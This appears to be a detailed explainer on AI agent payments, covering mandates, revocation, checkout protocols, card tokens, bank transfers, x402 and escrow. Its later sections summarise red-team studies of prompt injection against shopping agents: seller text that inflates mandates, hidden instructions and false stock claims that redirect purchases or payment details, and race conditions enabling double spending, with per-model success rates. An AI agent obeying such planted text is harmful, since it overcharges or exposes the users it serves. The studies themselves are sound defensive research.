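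She can instead block the agent's access to her money by setting her wallet to stop releasing tokens to it. If she uses two wallets, she has to change the setting in both. If a wallet has no such setting, she may have to cancel the card, which also stops her other payments on it.

A status list is a more precise way to withdraw permission. In OID4Pay's *SD-JWT VC mandate*, a draft format for agents' payment permissions, each mandate contains the address of a published list and its own position on that list. To withdraw the mandate, the list's publisher changes the entry at that position. A shop or bank checks the entry before accepting a payment.

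A firm that saves time by keeping a copy of the list may miss a recent withdrawal. What an agent could spend after the withdrawal is roughly

payments per hour × age of the copy in hours × average payment.

GLEIF imagines research agents that each make 10,000 tiny payments a day, or about 417 an hour. At $0.39 each, the average it cites for x402, an hour-old copy would let such an agent spend about $160 after its owner withdrew permission. For an irreversible €400,000 transfer, even a minute could be too long. GLEIF does not say who should set the maximum age or who bears the loss in the meantime. A sensible starting point would be for the firm that chose to rely on an old copy to bear the loss, since it saved the cost of checking.

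Withdrawing permission doesn't undo a purchase. If the wallet has already released a token, someone has to cancel the token as well. If the grocer has already accepted the order, the shopper has to rely on its cancellation terms.

Changing a permission is harder than ending it. Say the agent has spent $180 and the shopper wants to reduce her December budget from $300 to $200. She signs a new mandate for $200. If the old mandate stays valid, the agent can spend the $120 left on it plus the new $200. If she withdraws the old mandate but the new count starts at zero, the agent can still spend $200, for a total of $380. Someone has to connect the two mandates and carry the $180 over. A shared record could do this, provided it keeps the history as well as the latest version. Subscription Insider points out that a later dispute may depend on what the agent was allowed to do at the time of the purchase.

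### When one agent passes work to another

Budgets and withdrawn permission are both harder to track when an agent uses other agents. Suppose the shopper's general assistant has the $300 budget and lets a grocery agent and a pharmacy agent spend up to $200 each. Each limit is lower than the assistant's own, but together the two agents can spend $400. Requiring each new permission to be narrower than the one it came from therefore doesn't keep total spending within the budget.

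There are two ways to keep the total at $300. The assistant could divide the budget, with $200 for one agent and $100 for the other, and keep nothing for itself. This needs no shared counter, but the pharmacy agent can't use money that the grocery agent leaves unspent. Alternatively, both agents could draw on a single $300 budget, which brings back the problem of simultaneous orders.

AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation between agents, but its rules for checking a chain of mandates would help. The firm that checks a payment must test it against the limits in every open mandate in the chain. If the shopper allowed only two shops and set a maximum price, the assistant couldn't add a third shop or raise the maximum for the grocery agent.

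Withdrawing permission has to work along the whole chain too. If the shopper withdraws the assistant's permission, the grocery agent's permission should end as well, even though the assistant signed it and the shopper may not know that the agent exists. A shop therefore has to check that every permission in the chain is still valid, and each additional link makes this slower.

GLEIF wants the original mandate to specify whether and how far an agent may delegate, and wants firms to check those limits at each step. It hasn't decided whether its Agent Mandate Credential should allow delegation or whether every agent should get a separate credential from a person. The question doesn't arise in its supplier-payment pilot, which excludes chains of agents.

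## Moving the money by card, bank transfer and stablecoin

With a valid mandate, a purchase still requires an order and a payment. The order usually comes first because the shop has to set the price before anyone can pay.

### Placing the order

An agent can fill in a shop's web page as a person would, but pages change and agents misread them. A checkout protocol lets the agent exchange structured messages with the shop's software instead. OpenAI and Stripe published the best-known one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), in September 2025. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page now credits Meta as a third creator and links to the version of 17 April 2026.

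ACP treats an order as a *checkout session*, a record that the shop keeps and updates. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* page defines five calls. For a pair of running shoes, they might work like this:

1. **Create.** The agent sends the product ID, the quantity and the delivery address. The shop replies with a price of $80, tax of $7 and a list of delivery options.
2. **Update.** The agent picks $8 delivery, and the shop returns a new total of $95.
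3. **Retrieve.** The agent can ask for the current state at any time. If its own notes differ from the shop's answer, the shop's answer counts.
4. **Complete.** The shopper approves, and the agent sends a payment token. The shop charges it and returns an order number.
5. **Cancel.** If she changes her mind before step 4, the agent ends the session and the shop releases the shoes.

The shop remains the seller and sets the price, tax and stock throughout. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle* page, the shop locks the session while it processes the payment and reopens the session for another attempt if the payment fails.

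If the connection drops during step 4, the agent can't tell whether the order went through. If it tries again, the shopper may get two pairs. ACP lets the agent attach a unique key to the request so that the shop can recognize a repeat, but the key is optional.

Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it developed with Shopify and others, in January 2026. Handa and Gupta (2026), in *Under the Hood*, present it as a common language for shopping apps, businesses and payment providers. Its checkout calls are so similar to ACP's that the payment processor Adyen matches them one to one in a table (Adyen's *Agentic cart API integration*). The larger differences are in what happens around the calls:

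| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent finds the shop's interface | By arrangement: the shop issues an access key. A public discovery file is still a proposal | The shop publishes a file at a fixed address on its website |
| How the shopper pays | With a token from a payment provider | With any method in the shop's file, such as Google Pay or Shop Pay |
| What happens if the shop needs the shopper | The shop returns an error, for example that she must sign in or pass a 3-D Secure check | The shop returns a link to its own checkout page, ideally with the basket intact |
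| Where she approves the order | In the agent's interface | On a trusted screen run by deterministic code, unless both sides support AP2 |

The link back to the shop is UCP's most useful addition. UCP's *Checkout Capability* (2026), in the version dated 23 January, gives an example of an order with three problems: the phone number is invalid, nobody has chosen a delivery slot, and the total is over $500, which this shop wants a person to review. The agent should correct the phone number itself and then send the shopper to the shop's page for the other two. The same version requires the shop to send a message with the severity `escalation`, which isn't one of the three severities it defines. This mistake could cause errors in a strict program.

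Under basic UCP, an agent can't finish an order alone. It must hand the session to a screen where the user reviews and places the order. Buying while the user is absent requires the AP2 extension, which adds AP2's two mandates to the final call, according to UCP.

UCP changes quickly. A new version followed in April (UCP, 2026), and in a September talk Handa (2026) described an August release and extensions to food ordering and hotels. Handa's slide lists Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Stripe among UCP's supporters, so two of ACP's three creators also support its rival. The slide doesn't show how many of these companies accept agents' orders.

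### What happened to Instant Checkout

ACP's first large test was Instant Checkout, which opened in September 2025 and let people in the US buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. OpenAI said Shopify merchants would follow. Buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid in the app, while retailers handled delivery, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

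OpenAI scaled it back six months later. On 24 March, its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) said the initial version "did not offer the level of flexibility" the company wanted. Merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

Few merchants had joined by then. Shopify has millions of merchants, but its president told investors on 3 March that only about a dozen were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify had told the research firm Forrester that the number was close to 30 and rising (*What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*).

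Shoppers were also less keen than OpenAI had hoped. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reports that Walmart found the conversion rate for checkout inside ChatGPT was one-third of the rate when ChatGPT sent customers to Walmart's website. This is one retailer's comparison, and people who click through to a shop may already be more determined to buy. Gap drew the opposite conclusion and began its own trial of in-chat checkout.

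TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* found that in March, after the announcement, OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. Lumar's vendor page *ACP* describes Instant Checkout as discontinued, which is a little too strong for that month. ACP itself has survived, and retailers such as Target and Best Buy use it to send their product lists to ChatGPT. When Lumar looked for ACP's public discovery file on 5 October, it found no merchant or platform that had published one. That search would have missed private connections, which don't need the file.

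In November, OpenAI returned to payments with a very different design. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets the agent pay through a shop's ordinary checkout page by filling in a substitute card number. The shop doesn't have to build anything for ACP or UCP, but it also doesn't get what those protocols offer, including structured prices and a session that both sides can inspect.

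### A card token from issue to charge

Under ACP, the agent pays with a token that has limits attached. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture* page calls these limits an allowance. Stripe's version is the *shared payment token*, and for the $95 shoes it would go through these steps:

1. The shopper chooses her card and approves the total in the agent's interface.
2. The agent's platform sends the card details to Stripe with the allowance: at most $95, in US dollars, at this shop, for the next fifteen minutes. It can add data that helps to detect fraud.
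3. Stripe keeps the card details and returns the token.
4. The agent gives the token to the shop when it completes the session.
5. The shop asks Stripe to charge the token. Stripe compares the charge with the allowance and, if it passes, sends a request over the card network to the shopper's bank.
6. The bank approves the charge, and the shop creates the order.

The shop never receives the card number, and the language model doesn't need it either. But the agent's platform handles it in step 2, so the shopper still has to trust the platform's ordinary software.

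Each restriction stops a particular kind of misuse:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most $95 | A charge of $950, by mistake or by a thief | A $95 charge for the wrong shoes |
| US dollars only | A charge of 95 pounds | A poor exchange rate if her card is in another currency |
| This shop only | Use of a stolen token elsewhere | The shop itself is a fraud |
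| Fifteen minutes | Use of a copy that someone later finds in a log | Theft and use within fifteen minutes |
| One use | A second charge for the same order | The agent asks for a second token |
| One agent only | Use of the token by another program | Someone tricks the right agent |

No single protocol guarantees every row. ACP's allowance covers the first four. Adyen, which also processes ACP orders, uses a single-use token. The main idea behind the *agentic tokens* in Mastercard's Agent Pay is to link each token to a particular agent.

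A Stripe token is useful only if the shop's payment provider can read it. Mastercard's card network issues its own tokens and can translate them back into the real card number for payments at any shop that accepts Mastercard. The network can also match each token to its registered agent, so it can refuse a charge made through a different agent.

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, already uses tokens issued by the card network. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with her face or fingerprint. The network issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge appears on her real card. Pogorelec mentions no limit on where the number can be used or how much can be charged to it.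 Without such limits, a dishonest shop that captured the number could use it elsewhere until it expired, so the expiry date would matter a great deal.

The wallet opened on 13 November only to adults in the US who pay for ChatGPT Pro. It accepts only credit cards, not debit cards, according to *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's help pages. The merchant handles refunds and the card's issuer handles disputes, as in any card purchase. OpenAI plans to add spending limits that would let an agent buy without asking. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

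Existing checkout pages can accept the wallet's tokens, but the fraud filters in front of those pages may block the agent's requests. OpenAI asks shops to let through requests signed with Web Bot Auth and is working with four fraud-detection companies. Some retailers ban agents outright, regardless of the token they use.

Cards also handle very small payments badly. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of agent payments on blockchains, that Agent Pay authorizes each payment separately, which is cumbersome for an agent that pays many times during one task. Fees are an even bigger obstacle. At a common US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, a seller who charges $0.39 for some data pays about 31 cents in fees.

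### Why a bank transfer is harder to reverse

In a card payment, the shop requests the money from the cardholder's bank. The shop can cancel the payment before settlement or refund it afterward. If the shop refuses, the card network has a dispute procedure that can recover the money from the shop's bank.

A bank transfer works the other way around. The payer's bank pushes the money to the recipient's bank, which on an instant system credits it within seconds. The recipient can then spend it or move it. If the payer's agent chose the wrong recipient, her bank can ask for the money back, but it generally needs the recipient to agree. Transfer systems were built to move money between accounts, and few of them have any procedure for shoes that never arrive. (Direct debits are an exception among bank payments, because the recipient requests the money and many schemes let the payer's bank return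 it.)

Because a mistaken payment is so unlikely to be corrected, the checks before payment have to be better. When an agent moves €400,000 for a finance chief, confirming the account number and the mandate before the transfer is far more useful to the chief than a perfect log of the mistake.

One way to limit losses is the Reserve Pay feature of India's UPI, an instant payment system that connects bank accounts through phone apps. Reserve Pay lets a customer set aside money for a particular merchant. The money stays in her account until the merchant draws on it. In October 2025, NPCI, which runs UPI, announced a pilot with OpenAI and the Indian payment company Razorpay that lets people pay through ChatGPT. The online grocer BigBasket was among the first merchants.

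Suppose a customer reserves ₹2,000 for her grocer. Her agent places orders for ₹700 and ₹900, which leaves ₹400, so a third order for ₹500 fails. Because her bank holds the reserve, it can stop two simultaneous orders from spending the same ₹400. Separate card wallets can't do this for a shared budget. But the reserve doesn't make a completed payment easier to reverse, so if the groceries are rotten, she still depends on the merchant for a refund.

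The UK has a similar system called *variable recurring payments*. A customer agrees with her bank on a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the bank refuses anything above it. Nobody designed this for agents, but an agent could work within such a limit without holding her bank login. Reserve Pay and variable recurring payments are useful components, but there is not yet a scheme under which banks worldwide would recognize an agent's authority, and the UPI pilot depends on arrangements that exist only in India.

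### How x402 pays for a web request

Suppose an agent that is checking a new supplier needs a company record, and a registry sells it for $0.40. With x402, the purchase takes five steps:

1. **Request.** The agent asks the registry's server for the record.
2. **Price.** The server replies "402 Payment Required" and lists the payments it would accept, including the stablecoin, the ledger, the amount and the address.
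3. **Signed payment.** The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer $0.40 to that address. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. **Settlement.** The server passes the authorization to a *facilitator*, a service that verifies the signature and submits the transfer to the ledger. The facilitator may also pay the ledger's fee.
5. **Delivery.** The server sends the record.

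The registry doesn't need an account for the agent, a card contract or an invoice, but it has to decide when to treat a payment as complete. If it waits for the ledger to record the transfer, the agent has to wait too. If it delivers as soon as the facilitator has verified the signature, the transfer might still fail, for instance because the wallet is empty by then. Most sellers could probably accept that risk for a $0.40 record.

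Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, list three ways to set the amount in x402:

- **Exact:** the agent authorizes the advertised price.
- **Up to:** the agent authorizes a maximum, and the seller charges for actual use. An agent might sign for $2 and pay $1.30 for a long calculation.
- **Batch settlement:** the agent deposits money in an escrow contract on the ledger, then signs a voucher for each request. The seller redeems many vouchers in a single transaction.

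The batch method makes very small prices practical. Ten thousand requests at a tenth of a cent each come to $10, and the ledger processes only a deposit and a redemption instead of ten thousand transfers.

In all three, the buyer's signature and the seller's own count of what it supplied entitle the seller to the money. The buyer doesn't automatically get the money back if the record never arrives. An exact payment can't be reversed once the ledger has executed it, so a refund is a new payment that the seller has to choose to make.

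In March 2026, Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain company, published the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which is similar to x402. Zhang and colleagues group the two together because in both, the server states its price in reply to a request and the agent answers with a payment. The main difference is that MPP also lets sellers accept cards, through Stripe's shared payment tokens. The same exchange of messages can therefore lead to a payment that a bank can dispute or one that nobody can reverse. An agent should consider this when choosing how to pay, since the more expensive option may offer more protection.

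MPP also supports sessions, in which an agent commits an amount once and then makes many small payments from it. Zhang and colleagues describe Tempo's ledger as suited to these sessions, with the parties exchanging signed updates and settling once at the end. MPP and x402 became much harder to distinguish on this point after x402 added batch settlement.

### How much real buying there is

x402 reports hundreds of millions of payments, according to Mohammadkhani and colleagues. At the average of about $0.39 that GLEIF cites, 300 million payments would be worth roughly $117 million in total. A single large retailer can sell that much in a day.

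Even this is weak evidence of how much agents buy. A developer testing a new server produces the same kind of transfer as a customer who wants the data. Ledger fees are often below one cent, so someone can run thousands of tests for a few dollars. A seller can also pay itself from a second wallet to look popular, much as the owners of agents in the ERC-8004 registry could review their own agents.

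Rewards for volume make this worse. Mohammadkhani and colleagues give the example of a middleman who refers buyers to a seller for part of the fee. A 1.5% fee on a $512.40 charge is $7.69, and the middleman's 60% share is $4.61. If the middleman is secretly also the buyer and the seller, it loses $3.08 on each fake sale and has no reason to continue. A launch bonus of more than $3.08 per sale turns that loss into a profit.

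Batch settlement can instead make the count too low, because one transaction on the ledger may cover thousands of requests. The ledger alone isn't enough to separate real purchases from tests. Someone would also have to identify buyers and sellers with no connection to each other and match the payments to services that the sellers delivered.

For consumer purchases, one of the more concrete figures is still the number of Shopify merchants on Instant Checkout, a few dozen, but OpenAI has largely abandoned that product. The new wallet may produce better figures, since every purchase goes through a normal checkout and requires a person's approval.

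### Weaknesses in machine payments

Zhang and colleagues find four general problems in agent payments on blockchains. They apply to x402, though most aren't unique to it.

First, a payment may have only a weak link to what the user wanted. The agent signs for a coin, an amount and a recipient. If the company needed the accounts for 2025 and the agent bought those for 2015, the payment looks the same as one for the right accounts.

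An agent can also misuse valid authority. If hidden text causes it to buy useless data 500 times, every signature is still genuine. Wallet limits help, and ledgers enforce them well. An owner can let the agent spend at most $50 from her account, or use a wallet controlled by program code that also enforces daily limits and approved recipients. Because a ledger processes transfers in order, if two payments are submitted at once, the second to be processed fails if the first has used up the limit. A budget spread across several ledgers has the same problem as one spread across several card wallets.

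The third problem is that payment is separate from service. The ledger can show that $0.40 moved, but not that the server sent the record or that the record was correct. This also makes retries risky. An agent that has paid and received nothing needs a stable identifier for the original request so that it can ask for the record again without paying twice.

A public ledger provides limited accountability. It records which wallet address paid which and when, but not why the agent bought something or who instructed it. When something goes wrong, an investigator has to combine the ledger with logs from the agent, the seller and perhaps the facilitator, which may be in incompatible formats.

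A company can accept an occasional loss on a $0.40 record but not on a $500 flight, so several groups want an escrow to hold the payment before it reaches the seller.

### Holding the money until delivery

An escrow holds the buyer's money until a condition is met. Card payments have a version of this, since the bank reserves the amount at authorization and the shop can collect the money when it ships the goods. In 2025 Coinbase and Shopify built the equivalent for stablecoins, the Commerce Payments Protocol. A program on the ledger holds the money, and if nobody collects it before a set deadline, the buyer can take it back without anyone else's approval.

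The Agentic Settlement Protocol (ASP, draft 0.6, 31 August 2026) adds rules for when to collect. Its three authors work at XDC AI, which would run the reference version on its own network. They point out that a seller's booking system has its own clock, separate from the payment's. If the two aren't coordinated, the buyer's money may stay locked after an airline has released the seat, or the airline may issue a ticket after the money has gone back.

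ASP avoids this with three deadlines. Let *t*ₑ be the time when the airline releases the seat, *t*ₕ the time when the buyer can reclaim her money, and *t*ᵢ the last moment when ASP's software will order the ticket. They must satisfy

*t*ᵢ + *M* < *t*ₕ ≤ *t*ₑ − δ.

Here δ allows for differences between clocks. The margin *M* is the time needed to send the collection request, get it onto the ledger and make it final, plus δ. The draft sets δ at 30 seconds and keeps *M* under five minutes.

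Suppose the airline holds a seat until 18:00:00, and the buyer's right to reclaim her money must begin by 17:59:30. With a five-minute margin, the ticket must be issued before 17:54:30. If the software misses that deadline, it must not buy the ticket, even though the seat is still available. Between 17:59:30 and 18:00:00, the buyer may be able to reclaim her money while the airline still holds the seat, but this harms nobody because no ticket can be issued.

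If the ledger is congested, the collection might still arrive too late, and the buyer would get her money back and keep the ticket. In that case, ASP makes the operator, the company that runs the escrow process, pay the airline, because the operator chose the margin. This is one of the clearer assignments of loss among these proposals.

A deadline doesn't settle whether the seller has delivered. ASP uses four categories, and the offer has to state which one applies before the buyer's agent signs:

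| Category | Who declares delivery | Suggested time to object | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The ledger itself | None | A digital asset on the ledger |
| Data commitment | The operator's software, based on the seller's order system | 24 hours | Shipped goods, travel |
| Attested | The seller | 72 hours | Work at the buyer's home, custom orders |
| Subjective | The buyer or an arbiter | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

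Shoes would fall under data commitment. The operator's software signs a receipt with the order and tracking numbers and puts the receipt's hash on the ledger. This proves that the software reported a shipment at a certain time and prevents anyone from changing the report later, but Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove that anyone shipped the parcel. The record makes a false report easier to expose, and the operator has to fund the refund.

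However, the seller gets paid when the order ships, and the 24 hours to object may run out before the shoes arrive. If the shopper opens the box on the fourth day and finds the wrong size, she can still request a refund within a longer window, by default at least 30 days, but the seller's system calculates how much she gets. ASP reliably carries out the seller's refund policy, which is of limited help to a buyer who disputes the policy or the facts.

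ASP does more to ensure that money is available for refunds. It takes a refund first from the seller's account, then from a reserve kept from earlier sales, then from proceeds the seller hasn't received yet, and finally from the operator's pool. To protect that pool, the operator limits how much refundable business each seller can have. The limit has to count offers as soon as the operator issues them. Otherwise, a seller with $90,000 of a $100,000 limit in use could receive a hundred $1,000 offers at once, each within the limit on its own, and end up at $190,000.

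XDC AI hasn't yet measured a deployed version, so its safety claims rest on arguments about the design. These claims also assume that the seller's order system is honest.

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, January 2026) proposes requiring stronger proof before the seller gets any money. The buyer's money goes into escrow while an agent carries out the task and collects evidence as it works. One tool proves what a website sent over an encrypted connection, and special hardware can confirm which program ran. A group of validators checks the evidence, and the escrow releases the money only if the evidence meets conditions set in advance. If the check fails or time runs out, the buyer gets a refund.

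TessPay requires more proof for larger payments. Below $10, it mostly relies on the agent's authorization and a simple receipt. From $10 to $1,000, it requires the full proof, and above $1,000 it adds more witnesses or proof from hardware, and may add a waiting period.

How well the escrow protects a buyer depends on its conditions for paying out. For shopping, Goenka and colleagues give an order receipt as an example of the required evidence. A shop can issue a genuine receipt and never send the shoes, and the escrow would then pay out on a valid proof. TessPay suits purchases of data better, because the website's response is the delivery, but it can prove only that the registry sent a company record, not that the record was accurate.

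Both proposals give the decision to whoever produces the accepted evidence. In ASP that is usually the operator's software, and in TessPay it is the validators, within conditions that someone else wrote. Neither has a cheap way to check what is inside a parcel. A card issuer doesn't either, but it can hear from both the buyer and the seller after the parcel arrives, which makes the card the better choice today for a consumer buying ordinary goods. Escrow is more useful where cards are unavailable or too expensive, or where an agent deals with a seller that no card processor has approved.

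### The rails compared

The table shows what each payment method offers an agent's principal as of early December 2026. The last column separates rules that already bind the parties from voluntary specifications.

| Rail | Can the principal get the money back? | Spending controls | Evidence kept | Standards in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card with a restricted token | Often, through a merchant refund or a dispute with the issuer | Limits on the token, plus the issuer's approval | Card records; the basket and mandate only if the parties keep them | Card network rules and EMVCo's card specifications; ACP, UCP and AP2 are optional |
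| Instant bank transfer | Usually only if the recipient agrees | The bank's own limits; a mandate check if the payer's firm has built one | The banks' payment records, with little about the purchase | Each payment system's rules; no common standard for agents |
| UPI with reserved money | Yes for the unspent reserve; afterward it depends on the merchant | A fixed reserve for each merchant, held at the bank | UPI's payment records and the merchant's order | NPCI's rules; agent payments began as a pilot |
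| Stablecoin through x402 | Not unless the seller sends a refund | Wallet limits, or the size of a deposit | A ledger entry with addresses, amount and time; vouchers for batches | x402 version 2 is an open specification with no common refund rule |
| MPP | Depends on whether the agent pays by card or stablecoin | Token limits for cards; a committed amount for sessions | Card or ledger records | A published protocol that firms may adopt; card rules apply to its card payments |
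| Stablecoin in escrow | Yes until release; afterward under the protocol's refund rules | The amount locked for each purchase | A ledger entry, plus a signed delivery receipt (ASP) or proof of the task (TessPay) | None for deciding delivery; ASP is a draft and TessPay a research design |

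## What signed permissions do not protect against

Restricted tokens, bank limits and escrow all take effect after an agent has chosen what to buy. Suppose a shopper lets her agent spend up to $100 on running shoes, and a shop has two suitable pairs, at $70 and $95. The shop's page makes a false claim about the cheaper pair, so the agent orders the $95 pair. She pays $25 more than she needed to, but the purchase passes every check because the shop signed the basket, the agent signed the purchase with the key she approved, and the price is under her limit.

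A signature protects an order from later changes, but the central weakness of signed permissions is that someone may have misled the agent before anyone signed the order.

### How a product page can mislead an agent

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers can mark which text came from the user and which from the page, but the model may still follow instructions in the page. The attacker can be the person typing to the agent (direct injection) or someone who leaves text where the agent will read it (indirect injection). A dishonest seller can carry out an indirect injection without breaking into anything, by putting instructions in its own product descriptions.

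Text that an agent reads, such as a seller's terms, can change what the agent asks the user to approve. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of AP2 version 0.2, demonstrates this with a user who wants a camera for at most $50. The seller's terms suggest that the payment may need headroom, so the agent drafts an open mandate that allows $80 and names no payee. A second AI component is supposed to compare the draft with the request, but an earlier update loosened its instructions, and it accepts the explanation. The user sees the extra $30 described as headroom and agrees. The seller then charges $80 for the camera.

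Aviv and colleagues ran this attack on their own test system and reported no success rate, so their test shows that the attack can work but not how often. The attack also depends on an AI component, rather than ordinary code, deciding whether to warn the user.

Misleading text can influence an agent after the user has approved a mandate, leading it to make a bad purchase within the limits the user approved. It can also influence the agent before any mandate exists, when the agent asks a wallet which cards the user has. If the agent names the wrong account and the wallet doesn't check, the agent receives another customer's payment details.

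### From the first red-team study to version 0.2

In the red-team study *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta built a shopping system on AP2 and attacked it to find its weaknesses. The system had four agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its one task was to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten normal runs, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten runs with instructions hidden in a product description, it ranked the attacker's product first every time, clearly contradicting the user's request in six. In another ten runs, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data and succeeded twice.

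That small test covered one model on one task and measured product rankings, not completed purchases. According to Aviv and colleagues, it also used AP2 version 0.1.

Version 0.2 doesn't solve the problem. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports attacks on the unmodified sample agents that Google published with version 0.2.0. The tests used the flow in which the user is present, and all the misleading text came from a seller.

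| What the seller's text changed | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 attempts |
| The signed basket, for example with an extra item or a different price | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 attempts |
| The choice between two products, both listed at their real prices | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73% of 90 attempts |

These rates aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier study, which used a different model and a dishonest user for the data theft. They also depend on the attacker's effort. The first attack worked 32% of the time, then 60% and then 90% as Louck and colleagues improved its wording. Google has accepted their report of that attack as a bug of moderate severity.

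According to AP2's documentation, checking limits keeps the worst-case impact of a misled agent "strictly bounded". Louck and colleagues tested this by applying two of version 0.2's limits to the results of successful attacks on 27 models. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 attempts to redirect the payment. A price ceiling set at the price of the requested product stopped all 534 inflated prices, but none of the 597 unwanted extras, because those didn't change the total. AP2's list of permitted items should catch the extras, though Louck and colleagues didn't test it.

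A tight spending limit also stopped the agent from switching to a more expensive product, but a generous limit did not, and people who set a budget for shoes usually leave some room. AP2's claim therefore holds for the amount spent, provided someone fills in the limits. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the limits empty and relies on the user to notice a problem. She would see the $95 pair on the approval screen, but not the $70 pair she could have bought.

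### A false fact works better than an order

The first two attacks give the agent an instruction, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions that come from web pages. That training does not cover the attack on product choice, which contains only a false statement about something the agent is supposed to consider, such as stock.

This attack worked on all 17 Google models in the main test, at rates from 23% to 73%. The more expensive Pro models did no better than average. GPT-5.5 accepted the false claim in 41% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Claude Opus 5 typically checked with the merchant, declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand or suggested a third product.

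Google's consumer assistant responded differently to the same false claim depending on where it came from. When Louck and colleagues pasted their strongest false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all 8 trials. When the assistant read the claim on a web page, it followed it in all 12. The premium version followed the page in 11 of 13 trials, and in one of the other two it identified the text as an injection attempt and refused. These samples are small, but a page without the claim never changed the recommendation.

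Evidence from Louck and colleagues suggests that neither a model's price nor its general ability predicts how well it resists, so a buyer has to test for resistance. Their broader conclusion, that a purchaser can't specify, verify or buy resistance, goes too far, since a firm could have chosen Claude Opus 5. The tests also predate the models released this fall, some of which may do better.

### AIP-Bench and flaws in the payment software

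Some attacks don't need to mislead a model. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, July 2026) catalogs 33 flaws that allow such attacks on three platforms. One of the 33 combines three others. The accompanying benchmark, AIP-Bench, measures success by simple facts, such as whether the attacker's wallet address appears in the payment request.

Fourteen of the flaws are in AP2 version 0.2.0, so that version is the one with the problem. They fall into three groups:

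- Three are gaps in the specification. For example, it does not enforce limits on payees.
- Eight occur in both the Python and the Go sample code, or in code they share.
- Three occur only in the Python code. One lets a program use the merchant's tools without proving who it is.

One of the shared flaws lets two simultaneous requests use the same payment token. In tests of this kind of race condition, a single server process never allowed double spending. Two processes allowed it in 30% of trials when the gap between checking a token and marking it as used was 0.1 milliseconds, and in 57% when the gap was 2 milliseconds. Race conditions can therefore defeat the deterministic checks that protect users from a misled model.

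The study's headline success rate of 100% needs some care, because Louck confirmed only one of the AP2 flaws on a running system and inferred the other 13 from the code. Firms may also write their own software instead of using Google's samples, although the three gaps in the specification would still affect them. Google's bug bounty program declined the AP2 reports.

AIP-Bench also includes 1,440 trials of language models, run on a platform called CoralOS rather than on AP2. A false directory entry contained an instruction to send a payment to the attacker's address. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always complied, GPT-4o did so in 68% of trials, and Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

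Those last three models should not be considered safe, because a model can refuse every order to redirect money and still accept a false claim about a product. In the tests by Louck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the false claim about shoes in 62% of attempts and Claude 3 Haiku in 30%.

### Where failures start and where they do harm

*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) classifies the threats to agents that handle money into five areas. The review draws on 142 papers, protocol documents and incident reports. It did not test any version of AP2, and its description of AP2, with negotiable payment intents and escrow, doesn't match version 0.2. The classification is still useful because it shows how little of the problem a mandate covers. The examples below apply the five areas to agent payments.

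| Area | Example | What a signed mandate does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent integrity | A false product claim changes the agent's choice | Nothing, if the purchase stays within the limits |
| Transaction authorization | An agent tries to spend more than the user allowed | Lets other firms refuse the payment |
| Trust between agents | A seller's agent lies about its service | Shows who signed, not whether the claim is true |
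| Market manipulation | One false signal makes thousands of similar agents buy the same thing | Nothing, since each purchase is within its own limits |
| Regulatory compliance | Someone splits a large transfer to stay below a reporting threshold | Leaves records, which someone still has to add up |

Mao and colleagues also describe 12 paths by which a failure in one part of a system does harm in another. Two are easy to confuse. In the first, a tool gives the agent false data and the agent makes a bad decision. In the second, the agent decides correctly, but a compromised tool then changes the payment. Hashes and signatures are good at catching the altered payment, but they do not prevent the bad decision. Guarding against that requires checking the data against another source.

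The review counts both paths among the most immediate risks. It treats some others as speculative, such as a model with a hidden flaw that defeats spending checks.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also buy the wrong thing when nobody is trying to trick them. Two studies from 2025 found early examples. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The models favored endorsed products and those in the top row, and avoided products marked as sponsored. Different models favored different columns. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with sellers' agents, the models tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

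Developers have since replaced the models, so the studies are a better guide to which mistakes to look for than to how often they happen now.

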